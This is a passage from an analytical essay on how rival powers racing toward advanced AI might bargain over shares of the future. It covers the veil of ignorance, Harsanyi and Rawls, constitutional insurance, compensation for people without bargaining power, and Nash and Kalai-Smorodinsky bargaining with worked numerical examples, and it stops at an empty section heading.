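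This objection is not decisive, because the alternative to an agreement is a race that the dictator might win. Suppose he would do 100 units of harm with the whole universe, and that harm is proportional to his share. If he has a 50% chance of winning, the race causes 50 units of harm on average. An agreement that gives him half of the universe also causes 50. If he could do a million units of harm instead of 100, the two options would still be equally bad. In general, when harm is proportional to the dictator's share, giving him a share equal to his chance of winning causes the same expected harm as the race.

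People who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in the ways of choosing Pettigrew describes, should prefer the agreement even though the averages are equal, because the worst outcome here is that the dictator gets everything. Pettigrew also shows that such caution can favour hastening human extinction to avoid a long and miserable future, which many would take as a reason to reject one of the assumptions behind it.

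If the harm a dictator does is proportional to his share of the future, an agreement is worse than the race when it gives him a share larger than his chance of winning. In Forethought's example, a country with a 90% chance of winning would accept an equal split. If its rival were a cruel dictatorship, that split would raise the rival's expected share from 10% to 50% and multiply the expected harm by five. A country that cared about this harm would want much better terms. It might get them, because a dictator with logarithmic value and even odds of winning would settle for just over 1% of the future. The expected harm would then fall from 50% to about 1% of what he would do if he controlled everything.

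Harm may not be proportional, however. The following table shows the units of harm on four different assumptions.

| How harm grows with the dictator's share | Race at even odds | He gets half | He gets 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Fast, then slower (square root) | 50 | 71 | 10 |
| Slowly, then faster (square) | 50 | 25 | 0.01 |
| All of it comes with any share | 50 | 100 | 100 |

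The last row is most plausible for people alive today. They need very little of the universe to live in, and any agreement that respects a dictator's sovereignty leaves his present subjects under his rule. In a race, the other side might win and free them. Their interests may therefore conflict with those of the much larger number of people who might live under him later.

Threats are another way a small share might do a lot of harm. MacAskill gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and bad things counted 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing. A dictator with 1% of the universe could threaten whoever held the other 99% in this way, whereas if one side took everything,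 there would be nobody left to threaten.

Some moral views also imply that the first resources devoted to bad things do most of the harm. Suppose there is a limit to how bad the world can be, as there may be to how good it can be, and the good and the bad are added up separately. MacAskill calculates that, on one such view, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars would be more than halfway to the limit of badness if it devoted the resources of a single star to bad things. But this view is a poor reason to reject an agreement, because almost any large civilisation would do that much harm, including one run by the dictator's opponents. MacAskill also doubts that badness has a limit, since it seems that one could always make a terrible world twice as bad by making it much bigger. That supports the assumption of proportional harm.

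In other respects, the harm a dictator does might grow slowly at first as his share of the universe grows. If he controls everything, his subjects have nowhere to go. Forethought argues that even one alternative system would allow comparison and healthy competition. If he held only half the universe, and people could leave for the other half or the comparison embarrassed him into treating them better, he might do much less than half the harm he could do with the whole.

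Forethought also suggests limits on how owners may use their shares, to rule out building weapons or doing what others regard as serious wrongs. Owners might accept such limits for little in return. MacAskill points out that a minority who care about digital minds could buy better treatment for them from a majority who hardly care either way. People should likewise be able to buy better treatment for a dictator's subjects if he is indifferent to their suffering, but not if he wants them to suffer or sees that he can demand more by pretending to.

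None of this resolves the objection that guaranteeing a dictator's rule is wrong, whatever the expected harm. People who object can reasonably feel more responsible for what they sign than for what they fail to prevent. But if they refuse to sign, the dictator still has a chance of winning and ruling everyone, including them.

### Whose preferences count

Calculations that treat a country as a single person leave out how its leaders would divide what it gets. This makes no difference if the country shares its resources equally among its citizens and each citizen's value is logarithmic, because the sum of their values is then logarithmic too. At even odds, the country's certainty equivalent would still be 100 units, however many citizens it had.

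Leaders may have other reasons to race or to share. A president who expected to lose office for giving away half the future might prefer to race, even if most citizens would be better off with the deal. A dictator who expected to die if he lost might take a share that was enough for him but very little for anyone else. Forethought assumes that countries care about orders of magnitude, which is plausible for many citizens, but negotiators would act on their own preferences or on their guesses about what voters will forgive.

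Tomasik accepts that bargains of this kind depend on power. A compromise can give everyone equal weight only if the people with power want it to, so a large population with a weak negotiating position would get little. The negotiator also doesn't have to represent the people he bargains for. MacAskill warns that if only a few people hold power, fewer moral views are likely to be represented in the bargain.

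An agreement could instead assign each country's share directly to its citizens. Forethought imagines the United States giving every citizen an equal number of tradable "star credits", but also describes a similar scheme in 1990s Russia, where the government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Star credits would be even harder to value, and a dictator might never agree to hand them out.

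## Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Negotiators know which country they represent, so nobody expects them to be impartial. Philosophers and economists have studied a purer case, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. John Rawls, who made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called this condition the veil of ignorance. People behind it don't know whether they are rich or poor, what talents they have or what they want from life, so they can't rig the rules in their favour. An AI race is a little like this, because nobody knows who will win.

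### The highest average or the best worst case

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a wealthy man who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official. That is only a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in society. With n people, he has a 1/n chance of each place. If u₁ is the utility of the first person (how much that person's situation is worth to him or her), u₂ that of the second, and so on, the man's prospects are worth

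(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is simply the average. A rational person behind this veil therefore picks the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls thought people behind the veil would be more careful. They would compare the worst position in each society and choose the society where that position is best, a rule called maximin.

The example below shows how the two rules differ. It divides humanity into three groups of equal size: the people of the country that wins the AI race, the people of the country that loses, and everyone else. The invented scores show how well life goes for each group. Under strict equality, each group scores only 60 because, in this example, keeping everyone equal wastes a lot.

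| Arrangement | Winner's people | Loser's people | Everyone else | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Rivals share | 90 | 90 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| Guaranteed floor | 85 | 85 | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| Strict equality | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Harsanyi would choose the guaranteed floor, which has the highest average. Someone applying Rawls's maximin rule would choose strict equality, because nobody scores below 60. Neither would let the winner take everything. The table simplifies Rawls's view, because he compared people's rights, opportunities and income, not their wellbeing.

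Harsanyi thought maximin absurd. Suppose someone in New York can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to take the Chicago job. The plane might crash, so maximin requires her to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, because they would in effect be treating the worst outcome as almost certain.

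Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it made sense under three conditions: people have little basis for estimating probabilities; the cautious choice guarantees something they can live with, and they care little about getting more; and every other choice might turn out intolerable. He later said the first condition mattered least. The choice is also permanent, so nobody can recover from a bad gamble by choosing again.

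These conditions fit a race for the whole future quite well. They are a good reason to prefer the guaranteed floor to letting the winner take all, but a much weaker reason to prefer strict equality to the floor. If a life at 55 is acceptable, it seems excessive to lower two-thirds of humanity from 85 to 60 to raise the rest by five points. Rawls's argument would favour strict equality here only if a life at 55 were intolerable and a life at 60 were not.

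Harsanyi can also allow for people's fear of disaster. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, we can infer that he values the $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. Similarly, someone who would accept almost no risk of subjection must give it a very low score. If losing the race scored −200 instead of 5, the average for letting the winner take all would fall from 40 to −28. So someone who maximises the average can still be very cautious if the scores reflect their fears.

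All this assumes that we can measure different people's lives on one scale, which many economists and philosophers doubt. Harsanyi replied that we make such comparisons whenever we decide which relative needs our time most. When we judge whether a diet rich in fish suits a student dormitory, we have to ask how much the students like fish, not how much we do. An impartial judge of a sharing agreement would have to try a harder comparison, between the life of a free citizen and that of a believer who wants to live under religious law.

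When experimenters put people behind something like a veil of ignorance, most choose to guarantee a minimum income. *Choosing Justice* (1992), by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes experiments with about 80 groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group discussed four rules for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a minimum income, or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between top and bottom. The students had to agree unanimously. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them accordingly.

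More than three-quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a minimum income. About one in eight chose the highest average with no minimum, and only one group chose to maximise the lowest income, the rule known as maximin. The results count against maximin, but they don't quite support the plain average, since students who cared only about average pay had no reason to set a minimum. Diminishing returns to income could explain the minimum, but the sums were so small that a sense of fairness may explain it better.

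The students were choosing how to divide a few dollars, and none of them was more likely than the others to come out ahead. They also knew that the experimenters would pay as promised. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people think is fair than of what governments would sign.

### Constitutions as insurance

Rawls's veil of ignorance is hypothetical. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider the uncertainty that people really face when they write a constitution. The rules will govern many future decisions, and a citizen can't tell whether she will win or lose each one, so she has a selfish reason to choose rules that suit the average citizen. Card players who discuss the rules before the deal are in the same position, since none of them knows which rules would help their hand.

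For such a citizen, the main question is how many people must agree before the group can act. If few need to agree, others can often harm her. Requiring everyone to agree prevents anyone from harming her without her consent, but it also lets each person hold out for better terms, and decisions may take forever. She should choose the rule that minimizes the combined total of the harm from others' decisions and the burden of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expect her to insist on near-unanimity for the decisions that could harm her most, such as taking away her property. By the same reasoning, someone who didn't know who would control a superintelligence should want its most drastic uses to require very wide consent.

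The theory predicts that politicians who fear losing the next election will want strong, independent courts to protect them once they are out of power. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg called this the insurance theory in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). Several factions, none of which could be sure of winning, wrote South Korea's 1987 constitution, which created a powerful constitutional court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated, the court began with less freedom to act.

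Statistical studies broadly agree that political competition goes together with stronger courts. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and found that domestic electoral competition helped explain which countries let courts strike down laws. They found no general evidence that federalism or the spread of international norms explained it. In Matthew Stephenson's earlier model, from *"When the Devil Turns..."* (2003), rival parties tolerate independent courts only if elections stay competitive, the courts are moderate, and the parties are patient and risk-averse. Stephenson also compared countries and found that political competition went together with judicial independence.

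Political competition doesn't always make courts more independent. Maria Popova compared courts in Russia and Ukraine in the early 2000s and found them less independent in Ukraine, where politics was more competitive. A government that might lose power and fears what its successors will do to it may care more about having obedient judges now than about having fair ones after it leaves office.

That is a reason to doubt that uncertainty alone will make rivals in an AI race generous. The race also lacks much of what makes constitutional insurance work. A party that wins an election may lose the next one, so it has a reason to respect the courts that may protect it then. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might never need such protection again. And because the race happens only once, gains and losses don't even out over many decisions, so a country's willingness to share depends far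 more on how much it minds risk.

### Insurance for everyone else

Bostrom and colleagues apply the veil of ignorance to AI. Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive, where it will be built or who will build it, although some places are less likely than others. Most people also benefit much less from extra wealth as they get richer. An insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the gains would therefore improve most people's prospects before they knew how they would fare.

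People can't easily buy this insurance for themselves. A worker who fears being replaced by AI could in principle invest in the companies that would replace him, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that some of the most promising companies are private or secret, and that a country committed to one industry can't quickly move into another. Much of the gain may be gone by the time it is obvious which investments are paying off. No private investment strategy would protect against some outcomes, such as a winner who ignores everyone's property rights.

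They make a similar argument about power. Most people would rather be certain of having power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of power over nobody's. Both options give a person power over one life on average. If ten people could either govern themselves or draw lots for one of them to rule all ten, almost everyone would refuse to draw.

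Bostrom and colleagues explain this by diminishing returns to power, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The certain option protects a person's own life, and control over somebody else's is a poor substitute. The example therefore supports inalienable rights more strongly than it supports giving everyone a fraction of the galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues themselves conclude that people should keep a decent degree of control over their own lives and immediate circumstances.

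Their case for a guaranteed floor depends on how cheap it could become. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give every human being $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year. If that is 5% of world output, the total must be about $6 quadrillion. That is 75 times world output in 2017 at market exchange rates, or a little under 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries.

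Growth of that size takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take around 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, expects that an economy run by digital copies of human brains could double every year or even every month. At those rates, six doublings would take between six months and six years.

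The richer the world becomes, the less it matters how generous its rulers are, as long as they are not completely selfish. If an extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% would do far more good than raising it from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that the priority in such a world is to minimize the chance that rulers give nothing.

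The same applies to other values that few people oppose but few will pay much for. A government that cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while meat is expensive to produce in any other way. Once it is rich enough, even a slight concern should lead it to stop allowing it. A ruler who isn't sure which moral views are right would also be sensible to give such values a tiny share of resources as a precaution.

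The $40,000 figure shows that an income floor could be affordable, not that anyone would pay for it. Whoever paid the income could stop, and people without jobs would find it hard to object because they couldn't strike. An income floor is therefore much safer when combined with the floor on power that Bostrom and colleagues also recommend.

### Rivals who know who they are

The parties in an AI race know much more about their own positions than people behind Rawls's veil. American negotiators don't know whether their country will win, but they know they are American, and they have some idea of the odds. Forethought calls this a partial veil and expects agreements to do more for everyone's welfare when the parties are more equally ignorant. Once the parties know their relative positions, the terms depend on what each could do to the other.

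The earlier table shows how much difference this makes. At even odds, each rival is equally likely to be the winner or the loser and has no chance of being anyone else.

| Arrangement | Average for a person anywhere | For a rival with a 50% chance | For a rival with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 40 | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| Rivals share | 65 | 90 | 90 |
| Guaranteed floor | 75 | 85 | 85 |
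| Strict equality | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Two evenly matched rivals would agree to share with each other and leave the rest of the world at 15. A rival with a 90% chance of winning would slightly prefer racing to sharing equally, so the follower would have to offer it a larger share. People's values are the same in every column, and only their knowledge of their own place changes.

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged this limit. They wrote that members of a dominant group, acting on economic motives alone, "would never rationally choose" rules that gave weaker groups an equal part in government. They also thought their theory had little relevance to a society split into permanent blocs, one of which was clearly ahead. Equal rules are attractive because today's majority may be tomorrow's minority, but Americans and Chinese do not change sides in this way.

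The veil is thicker within a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that at present almost everyone in the United States might agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to seize full control of the government. An ordinary American is vastly more likely to live under such a ruler than to become one. Agreement will get harder as it becomes clearer who could gain the most power from AI, because those people will resist the restrictions. If the parties agree earlier, they know less about who will gain power, but they also understand less about what they are signing.

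A rival could choose to ignore its advantage. Harsanyi notes that the equal chance of being anyone can express the moral principle that everyone's interests count equally, rather than a claim about probability. A country with a 90% chance of winning could accept this principle and support the guaranteed floor. But it would then be acting out of fairness, whereas a sharing agreement was attractive because selfish rivals would want it too.

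### People with nothing to offer

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning the race. They would gain more from insurance than anyone, but they can't offer any in return, because they would never control the future in a world where a superpower needed their help. In the example, each rival gives up five points by including the rest of the world and gets nothing back. A few smaller countries do have something to bargain with. Taiwan makes advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them, so both could demand something for their cooperation while the leaders still need it.

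An agreement that benefits both contenders might harm everyone else. *Other Cooperation Mechanisms*, an appendix to a textbook on AI safety, warns that veils of ignorance can help groups overcome competitive pressure but can also encourage dangerous collusion among AI developers. Two companies that had agreed to share the future would have less reason to resist each other's attempts to dominate the public.

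Bostrom and colleagues make a separate argument for including everyone, based on risk. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to any danger that superintelligence creates. She did not agree to this, and if superintelligence kills her, nobody can compensate her afterwards. They argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things go well. More generally, they propose that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially where compensation after the harm would be impossible.

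Unlike a contender's claim to a share under a bargain, the girl's claim doesn't depend on her chance of winning, her usefulness to the winner or her attitude to risk. The two arguments can support the same payment, but they differ on who has a right to complain if it never arrives. If the United States and China cancelled their agreement by mutual consent, neither would have wronged the other, but they might still have wronged the girl.

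The risk argument doesn't settle how large her share should be. Bostrom and colleagues ask for a "commensurate portion" of the benefits but don't calculate what would be fair for, say, a 1% risk of death. They also warn that compensating people for every risk could discourage useful experiments, since inventors would have to pay for the dangers they create without being paid for all the good they do. But that would be an odd reason to give her nothing when the gains could be as large as they imagine.

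Future people are in a weaker position still because they can't threaten, trade or object, and an agreement about space could affect far more of them than there are people alive today. Rawls tried to include them by asking each generation to save as much for later generations as it could reasonably expect earlier ones to have saved for it. He also required that principles of justice contain no proper names, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A treaty that gave half of all galaxies to the United States and half to China would fail that test because it names both countries.

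Harsanyi's method is also hard to apply to the future, because it assumes a fixed number of people. An agreement to settle space, or to leave it empty, would change that number enormously. If the person behind the veil is certain to exist, he would choose the highest average welfare, which might belong to a tiny population living in luxury. If he might never exist, his choice depends on how bad that would be for him, and the method gives no way to work that out.

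### Whether unanimous agreement makes a deal right

Forethought defends early agreements by arguing that there is a compelling reason to prefer an arrangement if it improves everyone's prospects by their own standards. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

On this principle, two evenly matched rivals are right to share instead of letting the winner take all, because their prospects rise from 52.5 to 90 while everyone else's stay at 15. But the guaranteed floor passes the same test, since it raises the rivals to 85 and everyone else to 55. Unanimity can therefore show that both options are better than a race, but not which one to choose. Once the rivals have agreed to share, moving to the floor would lower their prospects by five points each, so the move would no longer be unanimous. The order in which people consider the options can thus determine how much outsiders get.

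The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's work. Suppose Ann and Bob equally want something that only one of them can have. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin. A person who averages their utilities must be indifferent, because either way one of them gets it and the other doesn't. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

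This doesn't contradict the Pareto principle, since Ann would rather have the thing for certain. But it suggests that people's chances matter as well as the final result. If so, an AI race at even odds is fairer than handing the world to one country, even if the result is just as unequal. A country with no chance of winning therefore has a stronger complaint than one that had a fair chance and lost.

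But a fair chance may not be enough. Two rivals who love gambling would both prefer a race to an equal split, even though one of them is certain to end up with almost nothing. We might allow this if they were private individuals betting their own money, but it is much harder to accept when two governments are betting the lives of citizens who would have preferred the equal split.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the Pareto principle treats all agreement alike, whether or not people have the same reasons for it. Two men might both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of killing the other. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to think the duel should go ahead.

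Overconfident rivals in an AI race are in the same position. If the United States and China each think they have a 95% chance of winning in Forethought's 10,000-unit example, each will demand more than half the prize, and both will prefer to race. Since their chances can't add up to 190%, at least one of them is badly mistaken.

Sharing agreements can also rest on conflicting beliefs. For example, two governments might sign a treaty under which a country forfeits its share to the other if its government collapses, because each is sure that only the other will fall. None of the deals in Forethought's own examples depends on the parties disagreeing about the odds.

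One test for telling sound agreement from the duelling kind is whether some single set of beliefs would lead everyone to the same choice. An equal split passes this test, because in the same example both countries prefer it to a race whenever America's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. If each country thinks it has a 70% chance, they can't both be right, but their agreement doesn't depend on that mistake because both would also sign at 50%. The race between overconfident rivals fails the test, because no single estimate of the odds would make both prefer it to an equal split.

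Rivals who don't have exact odds in mind may fail to agree even when they have the same information. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who accept that one option is at least as good as another only if that holds under every belief they consider reasonable. Suppose both countries think the American chance of winning could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The United States won't accept that an equal split is at least as good as racing, because racing would be better for it if that chance were 95%. China won't accept it either, because racing would be better for China if the chance were 5%. Each refuses because of odds at which the other would be very eager to agree to the split.

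## How the size of each share would be bargained

Rivals who agree on the odds and want to share the future still have to decide how much each gets. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning Forethought's 10,000-unit race, in which each country's value rises with the logarithm of the units it gets. The United States would accept any guaranteed share above 16% of the future, and China would accept any share above 0.06%. Both would prefer any division that gives the United States between 16% and 99.94% to a race, but they would disagree strongly about which one to choose.

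Deciding the size of each share is what economists call a bargaining problem. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, such a problem consists of the agreements the parties could reach and a disagreement point, which is what each party can expect if they don't agree. In an AI race, the disagreement point depends on each side's chance of winning and on how badly the loser would fare.

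### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He looked for a rule that would tell them which bargain to make, and he wanted it to meet these conditions:

- No other available agreement is better for both people.
- If their positions are identical, they do equally well.
- The result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's value. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten changes nothing.
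- Ruling out agreements that they wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the one they choose.

Only one rule meets all four. If u₁ and u₂ are what an agreement is worth to the two people, and d₁ and d₂ are what they can expect without one, they should choose the agreement with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

which is the product of their gains. Gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 have a product of only 9, so the rule tends to avoid deals in which one person gains very little. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. The product is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5.

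Tomasik applies the rule to his race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, this time giving the ecologists an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. On the same curve as before, a compromise worth x to the welfarists is worth 100 − x²/100 to the ecologists. Some possible compromises follow.

| Value to welfarists | Value to ecologists | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
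|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.2 | 6 | 13.2 | 79 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118 |
| 38 | 85.6 | 18 | 5.6 | 100 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Tomasik tries values in steps of two and finds the highest product near 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. The exact answer is 33.3 and 88.9. The welfarists gain 13.3 points and the ecologists 8.9, even though the ecologists are much stronger. The welfarists gain more because, at this point on the curve, each point the ecologists give up is worth 1.5 points to the welfarists.

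A weak party can also get more than its odds would suggest if it has something to offer. In Tomasik's race between a paperclip faction with a two-thirds chance of winning and a staple faction with a one-third chance, suppose that staples can be designed to hold paperclips. The staple faction can demand more than a third of the metal in return for using this design. If every tonne of staples could hold half a tonne's worth of paperclips, Nash's rule would give each faction half of the metal. The paperclip faction would then get 75% of the value of total victory, compared with the 67% it could expect from racing.

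### An 80% favourite

In the 10,000-unit race, winning is worth 4 points and losing is worth 0, so at these odds racing is worth 3.2 points to the United States and 0.8 to China. If the United States gets a share s of the total, it gains 0.8 + log(s) points compared with racing and China gains 3.2 + log(1 − s). The product of the two gains is highest when s is about 78.5%. The United States then gets about 7,850 units and gains 0.69 points, while China gets about 2,150 units and gains 2.53.

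The American share comes out close to 80% because losing is so disastrous. The deal benefits the United States mostly by removing a 20% chance of ruin and China mostly by removing an 80% chance, so China's gain in value is roughly four times the American gain. With logarithmic value, Nash's rule always divides the resources in inverse proportion to these gains, so the United States gets nearly four times as much as China. With a 60% chance of winning, the United States would get 59%, and with a 90% chance it would get 88%. This is close to Tomasik and James Fearon's rule of thumb that each side should get roughly its chance of winning.

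The rule of thumb fails when one side is more averse to risk than the other. Suppose each country is equally likely to win, but China has logarithmic value and the United States is risk-neutral. Nash's rule then gives the United States about 8,620 units and China 1,380. If both were equally cautious, they would get 5,000 each. China's fear of losing makes it eager to settle, and the United States can use that to demand a larger share. Each country therefore has a reason to seem less worried about the race than it is.

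### Disagreements about what is fair

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different conditions that also lead to a single answer. They dropped Nash's condition that ruling out agreements nobody would have chosen should not change the outcome, and instead required that a party never do worse because its opportunities have improved. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped to get.

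This makes almost no difference in Tomasik's example, where the result is 33.5 for the welfarists and 88.8 for the ecologists. In the 10,000-unit race with an 80% favourite, the United States gets 74% instead of 78.5%. The difference is about 450 units, more than 20 times what the two countries control today.

The rules differ more if the options change. Suppose the two countries first agree that neither may control more than 90% of the future. Under Nash's rule, the United States still gets 78.5%, because that share is already below the limit. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, its share falls from 74% to 70%, because the most it could get is now smaller. It isn't obvious which result is fairer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reviews both rules and concludes that Nash's may be a good Schelling point, meaning an option that each party can expect the other to pick without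 discussion.

The United States and China might use neither of these two rules. China has about four times as many people, so it might propose dividing the future by population. That would leave the United States with about a fifth, which it should still prefer to racing even if it had an 80% chance of winning. Others might think an equal split is the only decent answer.

Any of these divisions can be stable once the parties expect it. If China is convinced that the United States will never take less than 99.9%, it should accept the remaining 10 units, because racing is worth only about 6 to it. If the United States is convinced that China will never take less than 84%, it should accept 16%. Each country therefore has a reason to appear unwilling to compromise, and if both succeed, they will race.

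Bargaining could also fail without any bluffing. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players can agree on payoffs of 4 and 1 or on payoffs of 2 and 2. The first option gives the highest total, the second is best for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin between them gives the highest product of average payoffs. All three choices are defensible, but two players who insist on different ones both get nothing.

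Stastny and colleagues ran experiments with AI systems that had learned to play such games separately. Standard methods for teaching cooperation failed when the systems could settle on different ideas of fairness. Systems that could switch between several ideas of fairness cooperated much more, but a player that readily accepts its partner's idea of fairness is easier to exploit. Diplomats can talk to each other in ways that these systems could not, so the experiments may exaggerate the problem for governments. The experiments are more directly relevant if governments leave the negotiating to AI.

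### When each side overrates its chances

In the examples so far, both countries agree that the United States is the favourite. If each thought it was the favourite itself, whether they could make a deal would depend on how quickly their returns diminish. A country with linear value demands a share at least as large as its estimate of its own chance of winning, so two such countries can't make a deal if their estimates add up to more than 100%. More cautious countries, whose returns diminish faster, could still make a deal with estimates that add up to well over 100%. The table shows how many of the 10,000 units it would take to satisfy both countries.

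| Each country's estimate of its own chance | Logarithm | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 502 | 7,296 | 12,000 |
| 70% | 1,262 | 9,884 | 14,000 |
| 80% | 3,170 | 12,864 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 7,962 | 16,236 | 18,000 |
| 95% | 12,619 | 18,069 | 19,000 |

Both countries would accept an equal split as long as each puts its own chance of winning below the limit given earlier, about 92% for the logarithm and 70% for the square root. If only one is extremely overconfident, an unequal deal may still work. With the logarithm, a United States that is 95% sure of winning needs 6,310 units, and China would accept the rest if it put its own chance below about 89%.

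Officials who advise governments tend to be too sure of themselves. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked about 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to judge how likely various statements were to be true. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements they rated 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time. Friedman's article, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), also reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements, so such training seems worth doing before negotiating over the future. The officials were judging facts about the world, not their own country's chance of winning a contest, and none of them was Chinese. But if leaders on both sides were 90% sure of winning, they would accept an equal split only if their returns diminished about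 as fast as the logarithm.

Political scientists disagree about whether two rational governments would ever fight because both are optimistic about their chances. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that they would not if both know that war is wasteful, that it happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and that it is about to begin. A rival's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, so each side should become less confident when it sees that the other is willing.

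Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War* that this argument leaves out how beliefs lead to war. One way is through a gamble over how much to offer. Suppose China has either an even chance of winning or a secret breakthrough that raises its chance to 90%. The United States doesn't know which, and it can make only one offer. China would accept slightly over 100 units without the breakthrough but would want 3,981 with it. If both countries value their shares logarithmically, the United States should make the low offer when it is more than about 94% sure that there is no breakthrough. If there is one, China refuses and they race, even though neither country has made a mistake.

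Exaggeration makes bargaining harder. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) notes that, to win better terms, a bargainer may overstate what she could get without a deal. If the odds were really even but the United States persuaded China that the American chance of winning was 80%, the American share under Nash's rule would rise from 50% to 78.5%. China knows this, so it would have good reason to distrust American claims even when they were true.

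### Betting on disagreements

Different beliefs can also make a deal more attractive. Critch gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27.

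Critch is interested in two nations that might jointly build a very powerful AI and have to decide how much it should serve each of them. He proves that if they have different beliefs, any policy that can't be improved for one nation without harming the other has to work rather like the robot. It must judge each nation's prospects by that nation's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time towards whichever nation better predicted what the AI observes. If the nations start with weights w₁ and w₂, and they gave probabilities P₁ and P₂ to what the AI went on to observe, the new weights are in the ratio

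w₁P₁ : w₂P₂

If the two nations have the same beliefs, the AI maximises a weighted sum of what they each want, and the weights never change.

If nations value resources logarithmically, each nation's share equals its weight. Suppose the United States and China start with half each, and the United States thinks an event is 80% likely while China thinks it is 40% likely. If the event happens, the United States gets two-thirds of the resources. If it doesn't, the United States gets a quarter. Both prefer this bet to a fixed half. If the United States won ten such bets in a row, it would have 1,024 times as much as China. A country with poor forecasters could therefore lose almost all of its guaranteed share through bets it was happy to make.

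The objection about duellists who each expect to win also applies to the bets. No single estimate of the chance of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to half a cake each. A neutral observer who thinks red and green are equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them, less than the 20 each could have had for certain. Two countries that want insurance against losing the future could reasonably forbid their AI to make such bets, even though each country would expect to profit from them.

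Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might think Bob knows something she doesn't, and offer him more control over the robot in return for his information. The theorem also doesn't set the starting weights, so the two countries would still have to bargain over them. Even an AI that ignored China completely would meet Critch's condition, because any change that helped China would leave the United States worse off.

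### Three or more contenders

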